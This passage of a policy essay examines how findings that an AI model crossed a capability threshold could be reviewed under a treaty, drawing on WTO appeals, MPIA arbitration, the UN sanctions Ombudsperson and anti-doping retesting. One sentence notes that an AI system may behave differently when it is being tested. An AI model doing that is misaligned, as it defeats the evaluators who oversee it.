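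A government that cannot block judges may decide not to join. The United States and China matter most, since a tribunal over AI training would achieve little without both. One compromise would let each of them name one of the seven judges and have the other member states elect the remaining five. If either refused to name its judge, the other member states would fill that seat too. Neither country could leave the tribunal without judges, but each would know that at least one of them was familiar with its legal system.

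According to CSIS, the United States wants WTO members to agree that each government decides for itself whether a measure is necessary for its essential security, and that no adjudicator may review the claim. A similar exception in an AI treaty would leave the tribunal with almost nothing to do, because states would order every halt on security grounds and could resist it on the same grounds. This is a stronger objection to a tribunal than anything in the list of 56 examples, and careful drafting cannot meet it, because the United States would have to accept a court on a subject where it has so far refused one.

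### If the tribunal cannot sit

When the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, the government that lost before the panel benefits, because it can appeal and keep its measure in place. Under an AI treaty, who benefits would depend on whether a halt applied during the appeal. If a halt began only after the appeal, the home state of a leading developer could block the appointment of judges, file an appeal that no one could hear, and let training continue indefinitely. If the halt applied from the first day, a rival could block the appointments, and a halt based on a mistaken finding would never be lifted. Under either rule, some government would know in advance that it could gain by disabling the tribunal.

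The proposal to make panel reports final suggests a way to discourage governments from blocking appointments to the tribunal. A panel chosen for the case would hear the challenge first, and its ruling would become final if the tribunal could not seat three judges within, say, 14 days. A government could not then be sure that blocking appointments would help it, since the panel might rule either way.

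For this to work, the treaty would need the panel as well as the tribunal. If the authority's own finding were the only earlier decision, making it final would give the authority the last word, and any state that trusted the authority more than the judges would have a reason to keep the tribunal's seats empty. The treaty would also have to stop states from blocking the panel. The WTO does this by letting either side ask the Director-General to appoint the panellists if the two sides cannot agree on them.

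### What judges can do with a test score

Some disputes over a finding are legal. Whether one success in hundreds of attempts counts as a "pass" depends on what the treaty means by the word, and appeal judges could settle that for every later case. Disputes about hints are factual, so judges confined to law would have to accept the panel's answer. If the disputes over all thirteen passes were about hints, the judges would have nothing to decide.

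The WTO's experience suggests that lawyers would try to get around such a limit. Article 11 of the Understanding requires panels to assess the facts objectively, so a government unhappy with the facts could argue that the panel had breached this legal duty. The WTO Appellate Body's *Appellate Body 2013 Workload Paper* (2013) lists such claims among the things that made appeals more complex. It also notes that the average panel report under appeal had more than doubled in length since the early years, to about 364 pages. Kaushik and Mann note that the duty dates from before the WTO, when there was no appeal stage, and may need rethinking now that there is one.

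The American complaint about domestic law would also return in a new form. Suppose the laboratory's protocol requires a second run when a result is "close" to the threshold, and the laboratory decides that 112 is not close to 100. The judges can overrule that reading if the protocol is treated as law, but not if it is treated as a fact about how the laboratory works. The treaty should specify how to treat the protocol, because otherwise the tribunal will have to rule on its own powers in its first judgment.

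A tribunal also needs a way to get new facts. The WTO's Appellate Body could not send a case back to the panel, and members have listed this power, known as remand, as a possible reform since the negotiations that began in Doha in 2001. Suppose the judges ruled that an answer given after a hint does not count, but the panel had never established which answers followed hints. Without remand, the judges would have to go through the test logs themselves or leave the score of 112 in place under a rule they had just rejected. With remand, they could order the laboratory to rescore the disputed tasks or run them again without hints, and the new total would determine whether the halt remained in force.

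## Willing states should arbitrate among themselves

States that want binding review can agree to arbitrate among themselves. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute accept a small group of decision-makers and promise to obey their ruling. Unlike a worldwide tribunal, arbitration needs only the consent of the states that will use it, so other states cannot block it, and it can start as soon as two states have signed. If they sign before any dispute arises, neither knows whether it will want to appeal the first ruling or defend it.

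The best example comes from the WTO. In April 2020, four months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the European Union, China and 17 other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) to hear appeals in disputes among themselves.

### How the arrangement works

The founders did not need a new treaty because Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (text on EUR-Lex) has always let two members arbitrate a dispute if both agree. The two members choose the procedure and must abide by the ruling. They have to notify the other members but do not need their permission, so the United States could not stop the founders.

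The WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020) is only a political commitment. The participants "indicate their intention" to arbitrate and say they will not file appeals against one another with the WTO's Appellate Body while it cannot hear them. In each dispute, the two governments become bound when they sign an arbitration agreement on a standard form, which they are supposed to do within 60 days after the WTO sets up the panel that first hears the case.

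Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, reported that governments had met this deadline in all eight disputes up to then. Pauwelyn is one of the arrangement's arbitrators, so he is not an independent observer. The EU and China took longer in a patent dispute, notifying their agreement in July 2023, more than five months after the WTO set up the panel, according to the award, WTO's *China* (2025).

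The panel gives its report to the two governments before it goes to the other members. Either government can then suspend the proceedings and has 20 days to appeal. If neither appeals, both waive that right, and the report takes effect by reverse consensus.

Three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, hear the appeal. They may discuss it with the other seven, which helps to keep awards consistent. They rule only on questions of law that the parties have raised and that they need to decide to resolve the dispute. They have 90 days to rule, unless both governments agree to an extension. The award binds the two governments without a vote by the WTO's members. If the loser does not comply, the winner can seek permission to retaliate with trade restrictions.

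The arbitrators also try to keep cases small. In the first MPIA appeal, they told the parties to limit their main submissions to 27,000 words or 40 per cent of the length of the panel's report, whichever was longer. They also asked the parties to consider dropping claims that the panel had misjudged the facts, and Colombia, which brought the appeal, made no such claims. The Appellate Body's last 20 appeals took 360 days on average, Pauwelyn notes, and it last met its 90-day limit in July 2014.

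The participants choose the pool by consensus, so any one of them can block a new arbitrator, just as the United States blocks new appeal judges. This has mattered less because the founding document sets no term of office, so arbitrators can stay until the participants agree on a change. The founders expected to start renewing the pool after two years, but the first renewal came after nearly five. On 1 June 2025 the participants put five randomly chosen seats up for renewal. They reappointed one arbitrator and brought in four new ones, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *MPIA Update* (2025).

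### Three appeals in six years

The first appeal came from Turkey, which was outside the arrangement. Turkey had lost to the EU before a panel over Turkish rules on making, importing and selling medicines, and the two agreed to use Article 25 for that dispute alone. Turkey announced its appeal on 28 April 2022, and the arbitrators ruled mainly for the EU on 25 July. A state can therefore accept arbitration once without joining a standing system.

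The two appeals under the MPIA itself are better evidence about compliance. In 2018 Colombia imposed anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. These duties are extra tariffs on goods that a government thinks exporters are selling too cheaply. The EU complained, a panel found several breaches, and Colombia appealed four of the findings. In December 2022, after 74 days, the arbitrators reversed one and upheld three. On one point they asked only whether a careful reader could have reached Colombia's interpretation, even if they would have read the clause differently.

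Colombia disagreed with parts of the award but promised to comply. In October 2025 another panel found that the duties still broke the rules after Colombia's first attempt to fix them. Colombia revoked all the duties on 11 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Access to Colombia's frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026). Compliance took more than three years, compared with less than eleven weeks for the appeal. That delay was tolerable because the duties affected exports worth only about €19.3 million a year, but in a dispute over an AI model, the model would be out of use before a three-year delay ended.

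The Chinese case is closer to a dispute between major powers over technology. Chinese courts had issued anti-suit injunctions, which forbade patent holders to sue in other countries on threat of heavy fines. The patents covered technology that products need to meet common standards, such as those for mobile phones. JD Supra's *EU v. China* explains that the panel found China had an unwritten policy of issuing these orders but upheld only the EU's complaints about transparency. According to Third World Network, the EU appealed on 22 April 2025 and China cross-appealed on 28 April. The award came on 21 July, 90 days after the EU's appeal. The arbitrators reversed the panel and held that the policy unlawfully restricted patent holders from enforcing rights that other countries had granted.

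China then told the WTO that it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice from its Supreme People's Court dated 23 September 2025. The European Commission is still monitoring compliance because the policy was never written down, according to The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy* (2026). The specialist blog China IPR reports no known new injunctions since the ruling but describes compliance as incomplete, partly because the courts have not clearly rejected the legal doctrine behind them. Still, China, one of the two leading AI powers, lost a case about its own courts and responded within about two months. This is the most encouraging part of the MPIA's record for an AI treaty, although governments care much less about patents than about their most advanced models.

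The award also drew criticism from South Centre, whose *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the arbitrators stretched the WTO's intellectual property agreement to impose obligations across borders. The United States made a similar complaint about the Appellate Body, so replacing judges with arbitrators does not remove the problem of rulings that make law. Okim and Akpamgbo's *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (2025) objects that participants cannot reject an award, whereas WTO members could in theory reject an Appellate Body report. That check was weak because the winner would have had to agree to the rejection.

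Other disputes between participants ended without an appeal. Canada settled with Australia over wine, and Costa Rica accepted a panel ruling in Mexico's favour over avocados. Pauwelyn thinks the promise not to appeal into the void may have helped in both. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* reports that the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. The arrangement may have caused this, but governments that dislike trade barriers may also be more willing to join.

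### Who stays out

The MPIA had 47 members at first, counting the EU's member states separately. It reached 61 in March 2026 with Barbados, Moldova and Liechtenstein (Grespan, *Reassessing the MPIA*, 2026). Cambodia became the 62nd member in September, and the group now accounts for 60.4 per cent of world trade (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026).

The United States and India remain outside the arrangement. According to Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, Washington argues that it reproduces the judicial overreach the United States objected to in the Appellate Body. India fears that if the arrangement works well for its members, the United States will face less pressure to let the Appellate Body return. Indonesia turned down an EU invitation to arbitrate and appealed to the inactive Appellate Body instead. Lari-Williams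 sees a two-track system emerging, with binding review for some members and "legal limbo for the rest". This could last a long time, since Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years.

Three appeals are also a small sample, and the EU was a party to all of them. Okim and Akpamgbo discuss the perception that the EU dominates the arrangement. Nobody has yet seen how the arbitrators would handle an appeal that doesn't involve the EU, such as one between China and Japan.

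### Arbitration over a halt

A club works well for trade disputes because each pair of members benefits whatever outsiders do. Belgian exporters regained the Colombian market even though the United States had not joined. A halt on AI training is different, since a government will hesitate to keep its own developers idle while a rival's developers keep training.

Suppose China, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed to arbitrate trigger findings and the United States stayed out. If the developer in the invented case were French, France could have the thirteen disputed passes reviewed. But no finding would bind American developers, who are already ahead of their Chinese rivals, so Beijing would have little reason to obey a halt, however fair the arbitrators were. Washington would have just as little reason to obey one if China stayed out. An agreement among sixty-two states that left out one of the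 two leading AI powers would therefore be less useful than an agreement between those two powers alone.

Such an agreement is legally simple, because arbitration needs only two consenting parties. It could also fix the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft, where either government can veto a pause. If the two disagreed, arbitrators from other countries would decide. Getting consent is harder. Okim and Akpamgbo call voluntary consent "double-edged" because a government can refuse to arbitrate if it expects to lose. Washington and Beijing would have to sign before any trigger finding, because afterwards both would know which of them benefited from delay. But Washington has resisted outside review of its security decisions, even in trade.

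The arbitrators would also need different skills. The MPIA requires expertise in law and international trade, which does not help anyone decide whether a tester's message to a model contained a hint. Technical assessors could sit with the arbitrators and explain the evidence without voting. MPIA arbitrators must have no affiliation with any government. Applying that rule to assessors would exclude the staff of the AI safety institutes, and many of the other qualified people work for developers. A workable rule would require assessors to disclose their ties and would exclude anyone connected to the model's developer, its competitors or the laboratory that ran the test.

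### What the clause would have to contain

Ratifying an AI treaty should itself count as consent to arbitrate every trigger finding. The treaty should not copy the MPIA, which requires a separate agreement for each dispute and so gives a reluctant government a second chance to refuse. Trade negotiators have already written something like this advance consent. Grespan reports that 67 WTO members have agreed to bring an electronic commerce deal into force among themselves once 45 have ratified it. The deal makes arbitration the default for appeals while the Appellate Body is out of action, with arbitrators from the MPIA's pool unless the members set up another.

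| | MPIA | Clause in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A political promise, then an agreement in each dispute | Ratification covers every trigger finding |
| Parties | Two governments | The developer's home state and the authority that made the finding |
| Question | Points of law in a panel's report | Whether the model reached the trigger, including disputed facts |
| Arbitrators | Three trade-law experts from a pool of ten | Three arbitrators with technical assessors |
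| Evidence | The panel's file | The full test logs, which the laboratory hands over with its result |
| Deadline | 90 days, or longer if both sides agree | A fixed number of days, with a stated outcome if the arbitrators miss it |
| Award | Final, but the loser may get time to comply | Final, and the halt ends or continues from that day |
| Withdrawal | Pending cases continue | Pending cases continue, and the state stays bound by the award |

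Making the authority a party would be new, because in a WTO dispute one government accuses another, whereas a trigger finding comes from an international body. Unless the treaty gives the authority the power to appear before arbitrators and obliges it to accept the award, France would still have to ask it to lift the halt even after winning its case.

The arbitrators should also hear the facts themselves, because the MPIA's 90 days cover only the appeal. In the Chinese case, the panel stage before it took just over two years. Article 25 recommends arbitration for issues that both parties have clearly defined, and a list of thirteen disputed passes meets that description. A treaty with a trigger as vague as "unacceptable risk" would give arbitrators a much less definite question to decide.

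The MPIA document does not say what happens if the arbitrators need more than 90 days and one government refuses an extension. An AI treaty has to say whether the finding then stands or lapses.

Any MPIA participant can leave by giving notice, but the arbitration agreements it has already signed stay in force. An AI treaty needs the same protection, or a home state could withdraw the day after a finding. The WTO's penalty for ignoring an award would be harder to copy, because the WTO limits retaliation to the value of the trade the winner has lost, and no such figure exists for a forbidden training run. The arbitration clause would have to name its own penalty, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to the state concerned, which would require the states that make those chips to be signatories.

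## An independent ombudsperson should review and recommend

Governments that will not let judges or arbitrators overrule them may still accept an ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates complaints about an institution and recommends what it should do. People can complain to an ombudsperson without asking their own government to take up the case. An ombudsperson can also read secret evidence that governments would not produce in open court. If recommendations take effect unless governments unite against them, they can have almost the force of a judgment.

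The UN Security Council has had an ombudsperson since 2010 who reviews its list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The sanctions are meant to prevent attacks, not punish past crimes, so the question is whether someone is dangerous now. An AI halt would be preventive too, and the evidence for it could also be too sensitive to publish. The comparison is much weaker on power, because most people on the list have no government backing them, whereas the developers most likely to face a halt are American or Chinese.

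### A blacklist without hearings

Security Council resolution 1267 of 1999 set up a committee of diplomats from the Council's 15 members to run the sanctions. People on the committee's list cannot use their bank accounts, travel abroad or buy weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the committee mostly approved American nominations with little scrutiny, as the legal scholar Andrej Lang recounts in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*. David Aufhauser, then the US Treasury's top lawyer, later called the process "almost comical". The nominating state did not have to attach its evidence, and a name went on the list if no member objected. Nobody warned the people concerned, heard their side or told them the reasons. To get off the list, they had to persuade a government to argue for their removal.

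The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to the list soon after the attacks. The European Union copied the UN's names into its own law, which froze his assets in Europe. EU judges have no power over a Security Council resolution, so Kadi challenged the EU regulation that put it into effect. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him. The EU had given him neither reasons nor a hearing, so he could not defend himself and no judge could check whether he belonged on the list. The court gave the EU three months to fix this.

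The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's short summary of its reasons, considered his reply and listed him again under a new regulation, No 1190/2008. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that this regulation was the subject of the second case. The EU's lower court, the General Court, annulled it in September 2010. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), a note from the Council's lawyers to the member states' ambassadors, reports that the judges insisted on a "full and rigorous review" and thought the summary insufficient.

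The Court of Justice dismissed appeals by the Commission, the Council and Britain on 18 July 2013. The EU could not sanction Kadi "without evidence to substantiate his involvement in terrorist activities", according to the court's press release, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013). The court reached the same result as the General Court, but for different reasons. The General Court had faulted the Commission for not disclosing its evidence, but the Commission had nothing to disclose except the UN's summary, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out. The Court of Justice therefore compared each of the UN's reasons with Kadi's replies and found no evidence for any of the reasons.

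The 2013 judgment requires an EU authority to give reasons specific enough for the listed person to answer. If the person contests them, the authority has to prove them, and the person does not have to prove innocence. The judges ignore any reason the authority cannot support, but one well-supported reason is enough to keep the person on the list.

The authority can show secret evidence to the judges without showing it to the listed person. The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified. If they find it unjustified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they decide the case without it. If they find it justified, they look for a substitute, such as a summary the person can respond to, and they may give the evidence less weight because the person has not seen it.

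Suppose that, in the invented case of the model with 112 passes, the authority withheld the logs of the thirteen disputed passes because the tasks described how to make a weapon. Judges who applied the Kadi rules would read the logs themselves and might order the authority to give the developer a summary, which could disclose, for instance, that the tester's third message named the faulty file. The developer could then argue that the message was a hint. If the authority refused to show the logs even to the judges, the judges would presumably disregard the thirteen passes, and the remaining 99 would not support a halt.

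### Why the Council never offered a court

The 2008 ruling alarmed the Security Council more than years of complaints from the UN's own human rights officials had. EU governments could not lawfully enforce a freeze that their court had annulled, so al-Qaeda's money could have moved through Europe. Lang's account of what followed relies on interviews with American and German diplomats, so its description of Russian and Chinese motives is second-hand.

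Denmark suggested an ombudsperson, and a group of mostly small European states campaigned for fairer procedures. Among the Council's five permanent members, Britain and France were the most supportive because the ruling bound them. The United States, Russia and China at first saw it as a European problem. In Washington, the State Department wanted to save the sanctions, while the Treasury trusted its own nominations, disliked the extra work and predicted that European courts would accept only full judicial review.

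The State Department won the argument partly by making the new office sound small, with its officials calling it a "focal point on steroids". The Focal Point was a desk in the UN Secretariat that received requests for removal, and Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) date it to a 2006 resolution. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1904 in December 2009, which let the Ombudsperson submit only "observations". The committee still needed consensus to remove a name, so any one member could keep a person on the list.

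The arrangement satisfied neither side. The British Supreme Court dismissed it as inadequate within about a month, as did the General Court later in 2010. The Americans had expected Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, to question listings only rarely, but 17 of the 20 reports she submitted in her first two years favoured removal. She also hinted to Council members that she would publicly criticise the consensus rule if they did not change it.

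In 2011, Council members discussed making the Ombudsperson's decisions binding. An American diplomat told Lang that this was "absolutely not acceptable". The Chinese deputy ambassador reportedly asked his British and French colleagues whether they could make the "problem with the judges go away" if China agreed to the reforms. Resolution 1989 instead let her make recommendations, and used reverse consensus to protect those that favoured removal. The Russians, who had nominated most of the Taliban names, agreed on the condition that those names move to a separate list that the Ombudsperson could not review.

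The Council accepted an independent reviewer only after ten years and a court ruling that threatened to make the sanctions unenforceable. The governments running an AI agency would be under no such pressure at first, and they would have little reason to create an ombudsperson later. States that want one should therefore write the office into the treaty.

### From petition to decision

A person on the sanctions list writes directly to the Ombudsperson, with or without a lawyer. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments, and can extend this to six. A "dialogue" of two to four months follows, in which the Ombudsperson usually travels to question the petitioner in person for a few hours to two days. The Ombudsperson then writes a report, typically 20 to 50 pages, and recommends that the committee keep or remove the name. The sanctions remain in force throughout.

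If the ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the ombudsperson recommends removing it, the name comes off 60 days after the committee has considered the report, unless all 15 members vote to keep it or one of them asks to refer the question to the Security Council. Lang notes that the Americans carefully worded that question so that the Council would vote on whether to remove the name, not whether to keep it. A single permanent member's veto would therefore leave the person on the list.

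The dates in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) show that in each of the three cases that finished between late September 2024 and late March 2025, the investigation took all ten months that the rules allow.

| Case | Petition reached the committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept, 7 October 2024 |
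| 109 | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept, 7 March 2025 |

The two unsuccessful petitioners waited twelve to thirteen months for an answer. Lionel Dumont, the petitioner in case 109, waited nearly fourteen, because his removal took effect only when the 60 days ran out. All three reports sat for eight weeks or more before the Ombudsperson presented them to the committee. Part of the delay comes from translating each report into the UN's six official languages, which has slowed as the UN has run short of money. In another case the UN could not pay for the Ombudsperson's trip to interview the petitioner, and the committee allowed two extra months.

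By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, of which 105 had completed the procedure. The committee granted 72 of those, or 69 per cent, and refused 33. The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. In 2024 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated on its website that the committee had never overturned a recommendation. When Lang wrote, no member had sent a case to the Security Council.

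These figures probably make the procedure look better than it is. The early listings were often careless, so the first petitioners had good cases. Governments now have to supply much more information to get a name onto the list, and two of the last three petitions failed. The office accepted only one new petition in the year to March 2025, and Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson at the time, suspected that many listed people did not know they could apply.

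### What the Ombudsperson gets to see

Confidentiality is the best argument for an ombudsperson over a tribunal. By September 2024 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, according to its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). Governments are more willing to share intelligence privately with one official than with a committee that includes their rivals. The Ombudsperson describes the allegations to the petitioner orally, without handing over the documents, and listens to the answer.

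Prost and her successors have applied a test she devised, whether there is "sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing". This standard is lower than that of a criminal trial, and it lets her successors take intelligence into account. They do not recommend keeping a name on the list based on secret information alone, and they give no weight to evidence obtained by torture. They ask whether the person belongs on the list today and do not say whether the committee was wrong to add the name.

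That last rule would suit an AI agency, which could lift a halt once the developer had removed the dangerous ability, without having to declare the original finding a mistake. But because the review would ignore the original decision, the developer could not use it to establish that the authority was at fault or to support a claim for compensation.

The Ombudsperson cannot order anyone to produce evidence, and governments may hold back material that would help the petitioner. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven states did not reply to the office. Lang lists 21 of the governments with access arrangements, including the United States but not Russia or China. An AI treaty could fill most of this gap by requiring the agency's own laboratory to hand over its test logs on the first day, since those logs would make up most of the evidence for a trigger finding. But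 if a finding relied on a government's intelligence, say about a secret training run, the ombudsperson would again depend on that government's goodwill.

Petitioners see the procedure differently. One lawyer described the dialogue to Lang as an "eight-hour-long interrogation" based on material that the lawyer's side had not seen. A petitioner has to persuade the Ombudsperson that he has no link to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and silence can count against him. Under the Kadi rules, the authority would have to prove the link.

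### Effective, but not a court

Prost and the legal scholar Devika Hovell argue that the Ombudsperson gives people on the list roughly what a court would. Hovell also thinks the office is better suited than a court to reviewing decisions as political as the Security Council's. Ben Emmerson, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, and the lawyer and scholar Gavin Sullivan disagree. Emmerson wants a structurally independent body whose decisions are final. Sullivan thinks the office has done harm by making an unjust list look respectable.

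The European Court of Justice sided with the critics in 2013, even though the Council had by then adopted reverse consensus. It reasoned in part that a wrongly listed person needs a court to declare the listing unlawful, which can restore their reputation as well as their access to money. Several petitioners represented by one lawyer got off the list but still had no clear idea why they had been on it.

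Kadi used both routes. He went to the EU courts in 2001 and won his final victory in 2013. FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013) records that the UN had already lifted its restrictions on him in 2012, after he petitioned the Ombudsperson. The office did what he most needed in far less time, but it would not have existed without his lawsuit, which complicates any comparison between an ombudsperson and a court.

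The voting rule seems to matter at least as much to the office's success as its reports, which admirers tend to credit and diplomats have praised for their legal analysis. Two or three members regularly vote against removing a name, and before 2011 any one of those votes would have kept the person on the list.

The committee came closest to overriding Prost in 2012, when she recommended removing Saad al-Faqih, a Saudi professor of medicine and critic of his government, from the list. Saudi Arabia lobbied to keep him on, and telephoned the British prime minister and the German foreign minister. Twelve of the committee's 15 members, including all five permanent ones, voted to override her, many of them to avoid offending the Saudis rather than because they believed the accusation. Germany, South Africa and Guatemala refused, and al-Faqih came off the list.

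The ombudsperson's reports are secret, a weakness that no voting rule can fix. Other petitioners learn nothing from a case except whether the committee removed a name. If an AI ombudsperson's reports were also secret and it decided that one success in 300 attempts should not count as a pass, other developers might never hear of it, and a successor could decide the opposite. In 2024 one UN member suggested publishing the reports of successful petitioners. Malanjum replied that greater openness must not make governments less willing to share information. Publication is less of a problem for test logs than for intelligence files, and an AI ombudsperson could publish the reasoning and leave out the tasks.

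### When the petitioner is a great power

Suppose an AI treaty copied the 1989 rule. The agency halts the American model that scored 112, the ombudsperson finds that the testers gave hints in the thirteen disputed passes, and she recommends lifting the halt. The halt then ends after a fixed number of days unless all 15 governments on the council vote to keep it. The United States, as one of the 15, would never do so. Every recommendation in favour of an American developer would therefore take effect, and the ombudsperson would in practice be a judge. The same would be true for a Chinese developer, or any developer with a loyal ally on the council. Excluding the home state from the vote would change little, since one ally among the other 14 could still end the halt by voting against it.

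An agency worried about catastrophe would probably refuse this rule. The sanctions committee can relist a dangerous man it removed by mistake, but if the agency lifts a halt by mistake, the developer may finish the training run within weeks. The agency's supporters would therefore ask for an easier override, perhaps the three-quarters vote that can stop a chemical weapons inspection. That would take 12 governments out of 15, the number Saudi Arabia gathered against al-Faqih. A threshold low enough to stop a reckless recommendation would also let a determined government defeat a sound one by buying or coercing votes.

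Referring a dispute to a higher council would not solve the problem if the great powers had vetoes there. China could veto lifting an American halt if the council voted on whether to lift it, while the United States could veto continuing the halt if the council voted on that instead. The wording of the question would therefore decide the dispute before anyone examined the logs. In al-Faqih's case, any of the five permanent members could have sent the matter to the Security Council and vetoed his removal, but none did. Presumably none of them thought keeping one Saudi dissident listed was worth damaging a procedure that held off the European courts. It would be rash to expect the same restraint when the lead in AI is at stake.

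The Security Council limits where it accepts this kind of review. Besides the Russian exception for the Taliban, a 2024 resolution gave its other sanctions lists new procedures under a Focal Point and left the Ombudsperson with only the ISIL and al-Qaeda list, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. Several of those other lists concern conflicts in which the permanent members back different sides. Their disagreements can also stall the sanctions committees. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported in August that the Council still could not agree on who should chair them that year. An AI treaty should start the countdown when the ombudsperson delivers the report, so that governments cannot delay a recommendation by failing to appoint a chair or hold a meeting.

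Reverse consensus looks better when compared with the two-member council in Scher and colleagues' draft, where either government can veto a halt. If the treaty let a halt end only on the ombudsperson's recommendation, and reverse consensus protected that recommendation, Washington could still get the halt lifted for a developer whose score fell to 99 on review, but not for one whose 112 passes were confirmed. The same would apply to China. Both governments would have to give up their veto, and the record of the 1267 committee suggests that each would first ask to exempt its own models.

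Developers in smaller countries would have the most to gain. A Canadian company could file its own petition and have someone read the logs. If the recommendation favoured the company, it would need the support of only one government on a council of 15, even if Canada had no seat there.

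## Specialists should retest and then arbitrate

A capability dispute is mostly about a measurement, so the first remedy should be for another laboratory to repeat the test, rather than for an ombudsperson to read the logs. If the second laboratory gives the same model the same kind of tasks and gets a similar score, most of the developer's objections no longer apply. If the score is very different, the two sides at least know they have to explain the difference. Arbitrators would then decide only what the second test could not settle, such as what the treaty means by a "pass".

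Sport has the fullest working example of retesting followed by arbitration. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies run together, writes a code that binds athletes in most organised sports. Accredited laboratories test athletes' urine and blood, a sealed second sample can be tested to check the result, and disputes can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, Switzerland. The procedure carries over to AI fairly well, but the measurement does not, because an AI system, unlike a urine sample, can behave differently when it is being tested.

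### From the bottle to the hearing

In anti-doping tests, collection officers divide the athlete's sample between two bottles, labelled A and B. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for the B sample to be tested, normally by the same laboratory, and can watch the staff open the bottle. A positive A sample is enough to prove a violation if the athlete waives the second test. Otherwise the B sample has to confirm the result. The sports body does not have to prove that the athlete meant to cheat, since intent affects only the length of the ban.

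Anti-doping laboratories must prove their competence both before and after accreditation. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* allows a laboratory up to three years as a candidate and three more on probation before it must either qualify or drop out. A candidate needs guarantees from sports bodies totalling at least 3,000 samples a year. After accreditation, WADA still sends the laboratory blind samples. Some are double-blind, so the staff do not know they are being tested. A laboratory that wrongly reports a positive result with consequences for an athlete must stop the affected analyses at once and fix the fault.

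WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires hearing panels to presume that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's laboratory standard. To rebut the presumption, the athlete must prove that the laboratory more likely than not departed from the standard. The athlete must also show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result, which is a lower hurdle. The sports body must then prove that the departure did not cause the result. For example, a technician's failure to initial a form may be a departure from the standard, but it would not cause a positive steroid test.

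Panels also presume that WADA's approved testing methods are scientifically valid. An athlete who wants to challenge a method must notify WADA first, and WADA then has ten days to join the case. If the case is before CAS, WADA can require the panel to appoint a scientific expert.

The sports body must prove the violation itself to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction". This standard is higher than a balance of probability and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and WADA compares it to the one most countries apply to professional misconduct. On appeal, a CAS panel, usually of three arbitrators, hears the evidence and decides the case afresh.

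Much can remain in dispute after laboratory testing is finished. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton, for example, tested positive in March 2024 for a substance that the body produces from the steroid trenbolone. 张 (2026), in *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*, reported that a US tribunal blamed contaminated oxtail and imposed no ban. WADA and World Athletics, the sport's governing body, appealed to CAS, which banned him for four years. On 3 December 2026 WADA announced that Switzerland's highest court had dismissed his appeal. The dispute was over whether the meat caused the positive test, which another urine test could not have settled. The case took two years and nine months, whereas CAS panels at the Olympic Games aim to rule within 24 hours.

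### What the 2027 Code changes

The new code takes effect on 1 January. WADA approved it in December 2025, according to Sport Integrity Australia, and World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes the later edits as technical. A copy of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* marked up against the 2021 text shows no edits to the laboratory presumption. It does show a new comment, which says that a breach athletes call "fundamental" cannot invalidate a positive result unless it could reasonably have caused that result. An AI treaty could settle in the same way whether a procedural fault alone should end a halt.

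The appeal rules change more. International athletes could already appeal directly to CAS, and lower-level athletes can now appeal there after going through a national appeal body. WADA's guide attributes this to a human rights opinion by Michael Beloff, who reasoned that if WADA can make a final appeal to CAS, every athlete must have the same right. However, CAS may overturn WADA's own decisions only if they are arbitrary. The authority behind an AI treaty would probably ask for similar protection.

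Under the code, a laboratory also can't analyze a sample further once a sports body has charged the athlete, unless the athlete consents or the hearing panel approves. Without such a rule in an AI treaty, an authority that feared losing could keep retesting a model until it got the score it wanted.

Another new rule requires a sports body to ask an independent expert for an opinion before dropping a positive result. If the body ignores the advice and an appeal later finds a violation, it may have to pay the other side's legal costs.

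### Who checks the arbitrators

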